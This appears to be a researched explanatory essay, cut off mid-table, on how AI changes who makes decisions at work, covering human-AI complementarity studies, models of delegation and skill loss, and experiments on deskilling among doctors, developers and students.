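N is the number of cafés and K is the number whose information headquarters can process. λ is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates her café with others, and α is the share of her effort's value she could realise without headquarters. With 20 cafés and an α of 0.2, coordination has to make effort more than 2.4 times as valuable if headquarters can process information from only ten cafés. If AI allows it to process information from all 20, about 1.2 times is enough.

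Retail chains were centralising decisions long before language models. In the 1980s, a system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to push and when to hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," said co-founder Debbi Fields. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also note that the four largest firms' share of American retail rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This is much weaker evidence for their theory, since retail changed in many other ways over those decades. They also accept that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

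Once the analyst records the caterer's January closure, software at every branch can use it, and the bank no longer needs her for that fact. The bank still needs someone to notice when the facts change, such as when roadworks close the caterer's street. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think people still have an advantage in rare situations with little data, in reading faces and voices, and in learning from a few examples. They expect this advantage to shrink as AI improves, though local decisions may still work better in turbulent periods. If headquarters' expertise also becomes easy to share, a branch may be able to settle questions it used to refer to headquarters.

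### Catching errors and taking over

A person who checks an AI's answers can catch mistakes before they affect the outcome, but can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort cases by whether the person's own judgment, the AI's answer and the final decision were each correct. If the final decision always follows the person and the AI when they agree, the pair beats the AI alone only when the person corrects the AI's wrong answers more often than she overrides its right ones. The pair beats the person alone only when the AI corrects her more often than it misleads her.

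In this invented example, the AI improves but the analyst does not. On her own, she would get 70 of 100 applications right both before and after the AI improves.

| | AI right on 80 | AI right on 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 68 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 27 |
| Only the analyst right | 10 | 2 |
| Neither right | 10 | 3 |

Suppose that with the weaker AI, she sticks to her own answer in 8 of the 10 cases where only she is right, and follows the AI in 15 of the 20 where only it is right. Together they get 83 right, more than either alone. With the stronger AI, she can correct the AI on at most two applications, so the pair does worse than the AI alone if she wrongly overrides it three times. If she chose between the two answers as well as before, they would get about 90 right together, five fewer than the AI alone.

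People may also make less effort to correct an AI that performs much better than they do. Campagner and colleagues found this pattern, which they call a dominance trap, in seven clinical case studies. They also found that even when people relied too heavily on the AI, the pair could still do better than either member alone, provided the two tended to make different mistakes. This is another reason for the analyst to check the original records as well as the software's summary.

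The analyst makes a separate contribution by taking over when the software fails, though in most weeks this adds nothing. Suppose she can handle 48 applications by herself during a week-long outage. If outages happen once every 50 weeks, keeping her ready adds about one application a week on average. If they happen once every 500 weeks, it adds about a tenth of an application. More reliable software reduces the average value of a fallback. The bank still needs her just as much when an outage comes, but it may not keep paying to have her ready.

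### What law and custom reserve for people

If a loan is invalid without an analyst's signature, she is indispensable even if she doesn't improve the decision. That would remain true with a better model, though a new law could change it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect that laws in finance, health, transport and criminal justice may continue to require human oversight, and that licensing may keep pilots, physicians and engineers involved. They note that rules on liability and insurance for AI decisions have yet to be written. Custom also matters, because many people may want a human judge to pass sentence or a human therapist to listen to them, whatever the software can do.

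A need for people that rests on law ends differently from one that rests on human skill. If a loan analyst is better than the software at spotting bad loans, the next model can erase her advantage without anyone deciding that it should. A role that the law reserves for her can continue after she has stopped contributing to the result, and then end on the day the law changes. Until then, the law protects her formal authority, though not necessarily her real authority.

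There is still a practical case for reserving some decisions for people. A person who could lose her licence or be sued has a reason to check carefully, and an injured customer has someone to hold responsible. The case is much weaker when she has no time to check, because her main role is then to take the blame.

Goal-setting falls partly into each category. The bank's directors may be no better than the software at estimating what a default costs, but they are entitled to decide how many defaults the bank will risk.

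### From tool to autonomous actor

Each of these inputs matters more at some stages of automation than at others. Korinek (2026) describes four stages in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, slides for a meeting of the American Economic Association. The last column applies them to the loan desk.

| Stage | Human role | Korinek's examples | What the loan desk needs from people |
|---|---|---|---|
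| Tool | Person decides, AI computes | Spreadsheets, optimisation | Everything except the calculations |
| Adviser | AI recommends, person approves | Credit scoring, search ranking | Missing facts, checks and a decision on each file |
| Agent | Person sets objectives, AI decides | Algorithmic trading, ad pricing | Risk limits, spot checks and cover for outages |
| Autonomous actor | AI interprets or sets objectives | Frontier AI systems, perhaps artificial general intelligence | Possibly only a legally responsible person |

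Korinek gives people no task in the final stage. He thinks AI is moving rapidly from adviser to agent, but he gives no measurement in the slides to support this. A single job can also be at several stages at once. The bank's software is an adviser when it recommends declining the caterer and an agent when it writes to tell her so.

*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models where people's work might move. In the model, questions lie at different distances from existing knowledge. Routine workers extrapolate from known answers, so they are useful only for questions close to what is known. Experts can work out new answers, though this gets harder as the distance grows. When AI that can do expert work arrives, human experts move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest.

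For instance, suppose a human expert's answer is worth 1 − d² at distance d, an AI's 1 − 2d² and a routine worker's 1 − 4d. At a distance of 0.1, the expert's answer is worth 0.99, the AI's 0.98 and the routine worker's 0.60. At 0.5, the expert's is worth 0.75 and the AI's 0.50, and the routine worker can't help. In the short run, managers use AI only for expert questions. In the long run, they reassign routine questions too, and AI may replace routine workers completely if it becomes nearly as efficient as human experts.

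On a loan desk, this would mean sending unusual applications to senior analysts and ordinary ones to the software. The model takes the supply of experts as given, so it does not cover how junior analysts would become senior ones without ordinary applications to learn from.

Such changes can be slow and don't always reduce the number of workers. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* cites research showing that AT&T took nearly a century to automate telephone switching fully, and that cash machines led to more people working in retail banking.

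### Does a person improve on the AI alone?

Studies of AI at work usually compare people who have it with people who don't. A well-known example is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When tasks were within the abilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, consultants who used it completed 12% more of them, worked 25% faster and produced work of over 40% higher quality. On a task chosen to be beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than consultants without it.

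Those comparisons show how much the AI helped or harmed the consultants. To find out whether people still add anything to the AI, researchers have to compare people working with the AI to the AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

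They illustrate this with two tasks from the same study. Both tasks had the same design, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each. The last two columns show the dependence measure introduced earlier.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Human dependence | AI-side dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 20% | −6% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 10% | 19% |

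Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, when the AI overtakes people at a task, they contribute fewer right answers and also choose less well between their answers and the AI's.

There were good reasons to doubt that the 2024 averages applied to newer systems. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that most of the experiments used systems that sort things into categories and took place before today's leading language models existed. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the overall loss disappeared when only studies from 2022–23 were analyzed. The losses were also concentrated in tasks where people chose from fixed options. Tasks where they created something, such as text or images, showed a gain of 0.19, but the sample was too small to distinguish this from zero.

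A new review by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, addresses part of this problem. It covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, this time by 0.35, so generative AI has not removed the shortfall.

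The second figure rests on only 171 of the review's 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each step. The review included only peer-reviewed studies, so it probably lags behind the newest models. Like the 2024 review, it can't capture tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone.

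In the 2026 review, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, where letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about worked better than having people decide every case. The review can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement, because the experiments that divided it may have differed from the others in other ways. But it suggests that people who review every AI answer are often in the wrong role, even when they have something to contribute.

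Some pairs of a person and an AI system do better than either would alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock using a standard ordering formula, and some also had advice from a language model. People with both the formula and the advice scored 0.534 on average. That was about 10% higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of the two alternatives, which were people with the formula and the model with the formula. The gain is an average over three simulated cases, and a firm with different products might not see the same gain.

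### Software and AI research in 2026

AI companies use their own models to write software and do research, and they publish figures on how much of the work AI now does. They also sell those models, so their figures deserve more caution than independent measurements.

METR, the testing organisation, measures an AI model's capability by its *time horizon*, the estimated length of task it completes half the time. Task length is how long skilled people take, and most of the tasks are in software. In METR's January 2026 table, the horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and just over three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable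 with its current tasks, so the true figure could be much higher.

A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace someone for two working days, because the model would fail half of the tasks of that length, and someone would have to find out which ones. The tasks used to measure the horizon also come with a clear goal and a way to score the result, both of which people often supply at work.

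Google and Anthropic report that AI writes a rapidly growing share of their code. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged into its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Neither company's figure shows who made the important decisions, since an engineer might write one page of instructions that determines what thousands of lines of code have to do.

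As AI takes over writing code, human review can limit output. Suppose a change to a program takes eight hours to write and one hour to review. If AI does the writing, people can spend those nine hours reviewing nine changes instead of writing and reviewing one. Writing code even faster would not increase that number. If AI code takes two hours to review because no one on the team knows how it works, people can review only four and a half changes in the same time.

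Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings are right, an AI that leads a project under supervision is closer to Korinek's agent than to his autonomous actor.

OpenAI announced in *Research Acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. But Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Counting those successes as the AI's alone would understate how much it depends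 on people.

*Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) offers a more independent check. It gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original researchers judged the quality of the two resulting papers and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the projects gave similar results. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, and the researchers were judging alternatives to their own work.

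## How delegation and skill loss reinforce each other

When the bank's software fails, the loan analyst has to do its work herself, but she gets little practice while it runs well. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem among operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Automation had taken over the routine work that gave operators practice for stepping in, but they still had to watch the system and take over when it failed.

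An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent a long time only watching may have become inexperienced again. When a reading looks wrong, such an operator can't easily tell whether the plant has a fault or their own correction was clumsy. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but there is no time for that in an emergency. Emergencies also tend to need unusual actions, which take more skill than routine work.

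Former manual operators supervised the first automated plants, and Bainbridge reported a concern that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. In a 2017 tribute that reuses her main title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch judged that the problems Bainbridge had raised were still unresolved.

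Bainbridge explained how automation reduces skill. Lower skill may in turn lead people to hand over more work, because the machine now does it better than they do. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this loop mathematically.

### The two equations

The model follows one person who does many similar tasks. Her unaided skill, s, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance. She delegates a share p of the tasks to an AI whose own skill, a, is on the same scale and does not change. Two equations describe how her skill and her delegation change over time:

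rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − d × p × s]

rate of change of p = k × p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − s) represents learning. She learns only from the tasks she does herself, and she learns more when her skill is lower, on the assumption that people learn from their errors. The other term, d × p × s, represents decay. It grows with the share of tasks she delegates and with her current skill, and d sets its strength relative to learning.

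In the second equation, (1 − s)² is the average loss on her own work, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible result. The AI's loss is (1 − a)², so an AI with a skill of 0.8 has a loss of 0.04. She delegates more when her loss is larger than the AI's and less when it is smaller, and k sets how quickly she adjusts. The factors s(1 − s) and p(1 − p) keep s and p between 0 and 1 and slow their changes near either end.

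Suppose the analyst has a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of her files, and the decay strength is 2. Learning is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and decay is 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.24, so her skill is rising. If she delegated 52%, learning would be 0.29 and decay 0.42, so her skill would be falling.

She reacts to how well recent work went and does not plan ahead. Nobody plans on her behalf either, though a real employer might.

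### If the share delegated is fixed

Suppose first that the bank sets her delegation at 30% and never changes it. Her skill stops changing when learning equals decay, or 0.7 × (1 − s) = 0.6 × s, which gives s = 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. Her skill moves toward that level whether she starts above or below it.

The larger the fixed share she delegates, the lower her final skill. At 10% delegation she would settle at 0.82, and at 60% she would settle at 0.25. Each share has exactly one stable outcome, and her skill collapses completely only if she delegates everything. The AI's skill makes no difference here because it affects only how much she chooses to delegate, and that share is fixed.

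### If delegation follows performance

Huang and Vishnoi prove that when a worker adjusts how much she delegates based on results, there are two stable outcomes. In one she has full skill and delegates nothing, and in the other she has no skill and delegates everything. Her starting levels of skill and delegation determine which one she reaches.

Between the two lies a balance point where neither number changes. Delegation holds steady only if she is exactly as good as the AI, so s = a. Her skill holds steady only if learning equals decay, so (1 − p)(1 − a) = d × p × a. Solving for the share delegated gives

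p = (1 − a) / (1 − a + d × a).

With a decay strength of 2, the balance point is 33% delegation (0.5/1.5) when AI skill is 0.5, and 11% (0.2/1.8) when AI skill is 0.8.

A worker is unlikely to stay at the balance point, where her skill matches the AI's. If she delegates slightly more, her skill drops below the AI's, which leads her to delegate more, and her skill drops further. If she delegates slightly less, she overtakes the AI and takes more work back. The balance point lies on a boundary that divides the possible starting points into those that lead to full skill and those that lead to dependence.

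Small differences near that boundary can have large effects. For example, two analysts might both have a skill of 0.4 and use an AI with a skill of 0.5. One starts by delegating 20% of her files and the other 30%. With the decay strength still at 2 and k at 3, the first overtakes the AI and ends with full skill, while the second ends up delegating everything.

### Better AI, beginners and heavy users

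If the first analyst has an AI with a skill of 0.8 instead, she still starts at a skill of 0.4 and delegates 20%, but she ends up dependent on it. With the weaker AI, she began to take files back once her skill reached 0.5 and her own work looked better. With this one she has to reach 0.8, and while she is below that level she delegates more and practises less.

Huang and Vishnoi show that a better AI lowers the boundary or leaves it unchanged at every level of human skill. Anyone who starts with less than perfect skill and delegates at least some work would become dependent on a good enough AI, but would end up with full skill if the AI were bad enough.

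Beginners are the most exposed because the boundary is lowest for people with little skill. A beginner has further to go before she catches up with the AI, and her skill grows slowly at first, so even a modest share of delegated work has time to grow.

Experts are safer from this cycle unless they delegate almost everything. Suppose an expert with a skill of 0.9 delegates 99% of her work to an AI with a skill of 0.5. She starts taking work back because she does it better than the AI, but her skill falls to the AI's level before she has taken back more than a few per cent. From then on, the AI does better than she does.

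### Early gains and later losses

The following path uses an AI skill of 0.8. The other settings come from Huang and Vishnoi's example: a starting skill of 0.4, starting delegation of 30%, a decay strength of 2 and a k of 3. A unit of time has no fixed length in the model.

| Time | Share delegated | Unaided skill | Average loss with AI | Average loss if she had never used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
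| 0 | 30% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 52% | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 100% | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

(The 100% figures are rounded.) If delegation had stayed at 30%, her skill would have settled at 0.54. Instead it falls towards zero.

Her results with the AI improve and then level off. At first she does better than she would have done without AI. By time 2 she does about equally well, and from about time 5 she does permanently worse. If the software failed at time 6, her average loss would jump from 0.04 to 0.78, more than twice what she would have lost working alone on the first day.

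Huang and Vishnoi prove that this reversal always comes for someone who starts out worse than the AI. It comes no later than the time she would have matched the AI by practising alone, which is about 5.1 here. With an AI skill of 0.5, it would come by time 0.74. A better AI therefore makes dependence more likely and prolongs the early gains, so problems take longer to show up in the results.

The analyst can still learn. If the software disappeared permanently at time 10, her skill would return to 0.4 in about three units of time, according to the first equation. She doesn't recover while the software is there because, judged by results, she has no reason to practise.

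### Is there a critical level of AI capability?

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) describes a similar loop but reports that human skill collapses abruptly once AI capability passes about 0.85 on a scale where 1 is full human competence. The title comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

Their skill equation also balances practice against forgetting, and adds a small amount of relearning that continues even from zero skill. Their delegation equation adds social pressure:

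rate of change of D = D(1 − D) × [γ × (K − H) + δ × average delegation]

Here D is the share of work delegated, K is the AI's capability and H is human skill. γ sets how strongly people respond to the AI's advantage, and δ sets how strongly they copy others. So a person who is slightly better than the AI may still delegate more because her colleagues do.

The threshold at 0.85 appears only in the simulations, which model 100 people with random variation and an AI that covers about 70% of tasks. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85 and 0.16 when it was 0.90. In the equations, full skill without delegation remains a stable outcome until K reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the earlier drop in the simulations to random variation, which pushes people over the boundary between the two outcomes.

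The threshold probably also depends on where people start. The simulated people began with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of their tasks, so an AI at 0.9 was better than most of them from the first day and an AI at 0.7 was worse. When Park and colleagues varied the rates of learning and forgetting, the social pressure and the range of tasks, the threshold stayed between 0.82 and 0.92, but they did not vary the starting skill. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the AI skill at which someone becomes dependent varies with where that person starts. A single threshold for a whole profession would therefore be misleading if its members differ much in skill.

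The claim that dependence is practically irreversible looks overstated. Park and colleagues write that recovering from no skill to half skill, with all AI removed, would take about 2,000 time steps. Solving their equation with the same settings gives about 92, roughly as long as full delegation takes to reduce skill from 0.8 to 0.05 at their standard rate of forgetting. Recovery would still be slow, but this result does not support their statement that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover.

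The evidence behind the model is thin. For each of four fields, including aviation and medicine, Park and colleagues chose a forgetting rate that reproduces one observed decline, but they could have found a rate to match any decline. They also fitted the skill equation to 102 national averages from PISA, the international school tests, across 15 countries, with internet use standing in for delegation. The fit was close, but it did not test whether falling skill leads to more delegation. They say current evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the threshold or the two stable outcomes, and they call the threshold a hypothesis.

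### How much depends on the assumptions

The prediction of worse results in the long run depends heavily on Huang and Vishnoi's assumption that practice alone eventually takes everyone to a skill of 1, while the AI always stays below 1. People often stop improving well before they reach that level. If practice could take the analyst only to 0.7, an AI with a skill of 0.8 would give better results than she could ever achieve alone. She would still lose her ability to take over, but delegating would not lower the bank's output in the long run.

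The main model unrealistically holds the AI's skill fixed, which probably makes it too optimistic. When Huang and Vishnoi let the AI improve over time, the boundary moves while the person is still learning. Someone who was on course for full skill can end up on the wrong side of it without having changed her habits.

The main version also assumes that she learns nothing from work she delegates. Huang and Vishnoi relax this assumption by letting her skill move towards the AI's when she studies its output. Her skill then no longer falls to zero when she delegates everything. If learning from the AI is as strong as decay and the AI's skill is 0.8, she keeps a skill of 0.4. But a person who is already better than the AI gets worse by studying its output.

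Even without such learning, a person with "no skill" may still be able to do some of the work. The general version sets a floor for what a person can do without recent practice. With a floor of 0.3, an AI skill of 0.5 and a decay strength of 2, the balance point moves from 33% delegation to 56%. How far skills fall in reality therefore affects both how bad dependence is and how easily people slip into it.

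Another assumption is that the AI performs equally well for everyone. An experienced analyst may write better instructions and recognise a poor summary sooner. When Huang and Vishnoi make the AI's results depend partly on the user's skill, the comparison that drives delegation weakens. If the AI were only as good as its user, the loop would disappear. Partial dependence makes low-skilled people less vulnerable to the loop, because they get less out of the AI, but it can make highly skilled people more vulnerable.

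People may also misjudge the AI. Overestimating it leads them to delegate more and makes dependence more likely, while underestimating it does the opposite. The fact-checkers' overconfidence made them less accurate, but in this model it would help protect their skill.

The assumption that matters most to defenders of AI is that a person has only one skill, since time saved on one task could go into getting better at another. Huang and Vishnoi simulate a version with two skills and still find two outcomes, but their version doesn't let people move time from one skill to the other. Park and colleagues allow this and find that a person who puts all the time saved on one skill into the second ends up with a slightly higher average skill than before. The benefit lasts only while the AI is good at the first skill and poor at the second. Once it is good at both, both of the person's skills decline.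 The analyst who stops summarising bank statements might become better at interviewing applicants, as long as the software doesn't become good at interviewing too.

In many jobs, the employer decides how much work goes to the AI. If the bank fixes the share, the simpler version with one stable outcome applies. Delegation and skill loss reinforce each other again if the bank keeps comparing the analyst's results with the software's and moves files to whichever does better.

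Nobody has fitted the Huang and Vishnoi model to real workers. Their worked example of fitting it uses invented data. Their proof of two outcomes covers only the main version of the model, and the results for most other versions rest at least partly on simulations. The decay strength of 2 in this example was therefore chosen for convenience, not estimated from data, and the 33% and 11% depend on that choice.

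### What would test the models

To test the loop, researchers would have to follow the same people over many tasks, recording how much each person delegates and measuring their skill without AI on randomly chosen tasks. Random selection matters because people who choose which tasks to keep may keep the easy ones, making their skill look better than it is. Researchers would also test the AI alone on similar tasks to measure its skill. From these measurements, they could estimate the decay strength and the speed of adjustment, and work out which side of the boundary each person is on.

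Huang and Vishnoi make three predictions that such a study could check. People on the dependent side should delegate more over time and lose skill, while people on the other side should take work back and improve. For people near the boundary, a small early change, such as getting access to the AI a few weeks later, should change which side some of them end up on. A more capable AI should lower the boundary, so some people who would have kept their skills with the old system would lose them with the new one.

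The claim that delegation and skill loss reinforce each other would be in doubt if the tasks a person kept doing herself did not predict her later performance without AI, or if early reliance on AI made no difference among people who started with the same skill. To confirm it, researchers would need to show that the same people delegated more over time because their skill had fallen. A drop in skill after a period of AI use would not be enough, because skill can also fall while the amount of delegation stays the same.

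## What happens to people's skill when the AI is taken away

The full loop between delegation and skill loss is hard to test, but researchers can more easily test one part of it by letting people work with AI, taking it away, and measuring how well they do alone.

An experienced doctor who does poorly without AI may have lost a skill, which is called deskilling, while a student who does poorly may never have learned it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human capability, calls the student's case *never-skilling*, a term it takes from Ke and colleagues.

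To show that someone has lost a skill, researchers need to know how good that person was before using AI and how much the skill would have changed without it. To show that AI stops people from learning, they can randomly assign beginners to work with or without it and test everyone afterwards. Random assignment is easy with students for an afternoon but very hard with hospital specialists for a year, so the evidence on learners is stronger.

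### Professionals who already had the skill

The best-known result comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors in Poland who search the bowel for adenomas, a type of precancerous growth. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes how the study worked. The doctors, who had all performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, got an AI system that flags suspected adenomas on the live images, but they had it only on some days. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months after.

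That is a fall of about a fifth. Riva and colleagues report that it is based on 795 colonoscopies before and 648 after. If we treat each colonoscopy as an independent observation, a simple calculation gives a 95% range of about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be small.

The study's main weakness is that it compares two periods and has no group of similar doctors who never got the AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) criticizes this design because it does not separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes over time. For example, if clinics began booking their higher-risk patients on the days with AI, doctors would find fewer adenomas on the other days even if their skill had not changed. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, says more studies need to confirm the effect.

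Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less careful rather than less able to recognize adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that constant exposure to such tools can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without them. The detection rate would fall in either case, but a doctor who had become less careful might recover within a day of being told about it, while one who had become worse at recognizing adenomas would need practice.

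A 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, comes closer to showing real forgetting. A group of accountants had used automated accounting software for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks, a problem that trying harder would not fix. But this software did not use AI, and one group of accountants is little to generalise from.

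*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a year-long study of cancer specialists at a North American hospital system with five sites. The hospital had bought an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans. The researchers worked with 42 people: 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 8 administrators and 7 dosimetrists, the specialists who draw up the plans. They ran 24 interviews and five workshops, and sat in on 52 sessions in which staff explained their thinking as they worked.

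The system succeeded on the hospital's own measures, cutting planning time by 15% and slightly improving the plans. But after a few months, some staff began to worry. One senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." A dosimetrist who used to draft three or four plans by hand now often stopped at one or two because the AI's plan looked good enough. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand.

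Staff trusted the AI most on routine tumours and looked more carefully at rare ones. One oncologist with 20 years' experience ignored its plan for a patient with unusual anatomy, while less experienced colleagues sometimes felt safe with the AI even on complex cases. Seniority may therefore protect people partly because senior staff know when to stop trusting the AI.

Most of this evidence is self-reported, and people can feel rusty without performing any worse. At one workshop, the researchers asked "a couple of dosimetrists" to make a plan without AI, and it took them longer than it used to. The exercise was informal and had too few people to measure an effect. It's also unclear who took part, because the paper attributes a remark about the exercise to someone listed as a physicist. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers changed the system during the year by adding a display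 of who had made earlier decisions and why. Ehsan and colleagues show how an organisation could miss deskilling while its results improve, but they don't show how much skill these specialists lost.

In Dell'Acqua and colleagues' Boston Consulting Group experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, consultants with GPT-4 did worse than those without it on a task beyond its abilities. Those who also had a short lesson in how to prompt it did worst, with 60% answering correctly, against 71% of those given GPT-4 alone. This doesn't show what happens to people's skill when the AI is taken away, because the consultants still had it when they went wrong. They had used it too briefly to lose their analytical skills and more likely relied on a bad answer, so taking GPT-4 away might have improved their results.

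### People learning something new

Programmers who use AI while learning a new tool may learn less than they would without it. Shen and Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), tested this at Anthropic with 52 software developers. According to The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine*, the developers were mostly junior and had to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library they did not know. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web, and half also had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o. The work took about 35 minutes.

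On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, the developers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code. The gap is large, but the estimate is imprecise because each group had only about 26 people. A rough calculation from the reported effect size suggests the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 percentage points.

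Developers who asked the assistant for explanations or asked it conceptual questions learned more than those who had it do the work. But the developers chose how to use it, and more curious developers may have learned more with any tool.

In a 2025 field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Some used an unrestricted tutor based on GPT-4, some used a guarded tutor that gave hints instead of solutions, and a control group used neither. Riva and colleagues report that the unrestricted tutor raised students' practice grades by 48%. In the exam that followed, without AI, those students scored 17% lower than the control group. If a typical student in the control group scored 60 out of 100, a typical student who had used the unrestricted tutor would have scored about 50.

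The guarded tutor largely prevented this harm. Both tutors ran on GPT-4, so this result is strong evidence that the harm came from how students could use the model. The result doesn't show that the guarded tutor taught students more than ordinary practice would have, and the experiment covered only one subject in one school system.

A test straight after practice may partly measure the shock of losing a tool. Barcaui's 2025 randomised trial followed up after 45 days, when that shock should have faded, so any remaining gap in performance is more likely to reflect what students learned. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) cites the trial as evidence of lasting harm to undergraduates' performance after they used AI for coursework.

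AI help doesn't always reduce learning. In another 2025 experiment, Fan and colleagues gave ChatGPT to some of 117 university students writing an essay. Those students wrote higher-scoring essays, but they gained about as much knowledge as students with other kinds of help and were about as able to apply it elsewhere.

Results produced with AI can easily mislead people about how well someone will work without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI, then alone again. Those who never asked for help kept improving, and scored 0.15 points higher in the last stage than in the middle one, on the study's scale of rewards earned. Those who used the AI scored 0.22 points lower. A supervisor who saw only the middle stage would have underestimated the first group and overestimated the second. Because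 participants chose whether to ask, the AI may not have caused the whole difference.

### Liu and colleagues' three experiments

Liu and colleagues ran the largest set of randomised trials described here, with 1,222 adults in the United States. In the first trial, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. For the first 12 problems, about half had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had each problem and its solution, so people could get the result just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone.

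Participants could skip any problem. Their pay was fixed and there was no penalty for a wrong answer, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign that someone had given up.

While they had the AI, participants solved more problems than the control group and skipped fewer. On the last three problems, after the AI was taken away, they solved 57%, compared with 74% for the control group. They also skipped nearly twice as many of these problems as the control group did.

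Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers left out anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to keep only people who could handle basic fractions. But people with AI could get three right by copying its answers. As a result, they dropped 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, which left the control group with fewer weak participants.

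In the second experiment, 667 new participants first solved three easy problems alone. Based on those results, the researchers this time excluded about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked examples and removed it before the test, so that both groups lost something from their screens. The third experiment used the same design with 201 people and multiple-choice questions on short reading passages. Participants had the AI for five questions and then answered three alone.

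| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
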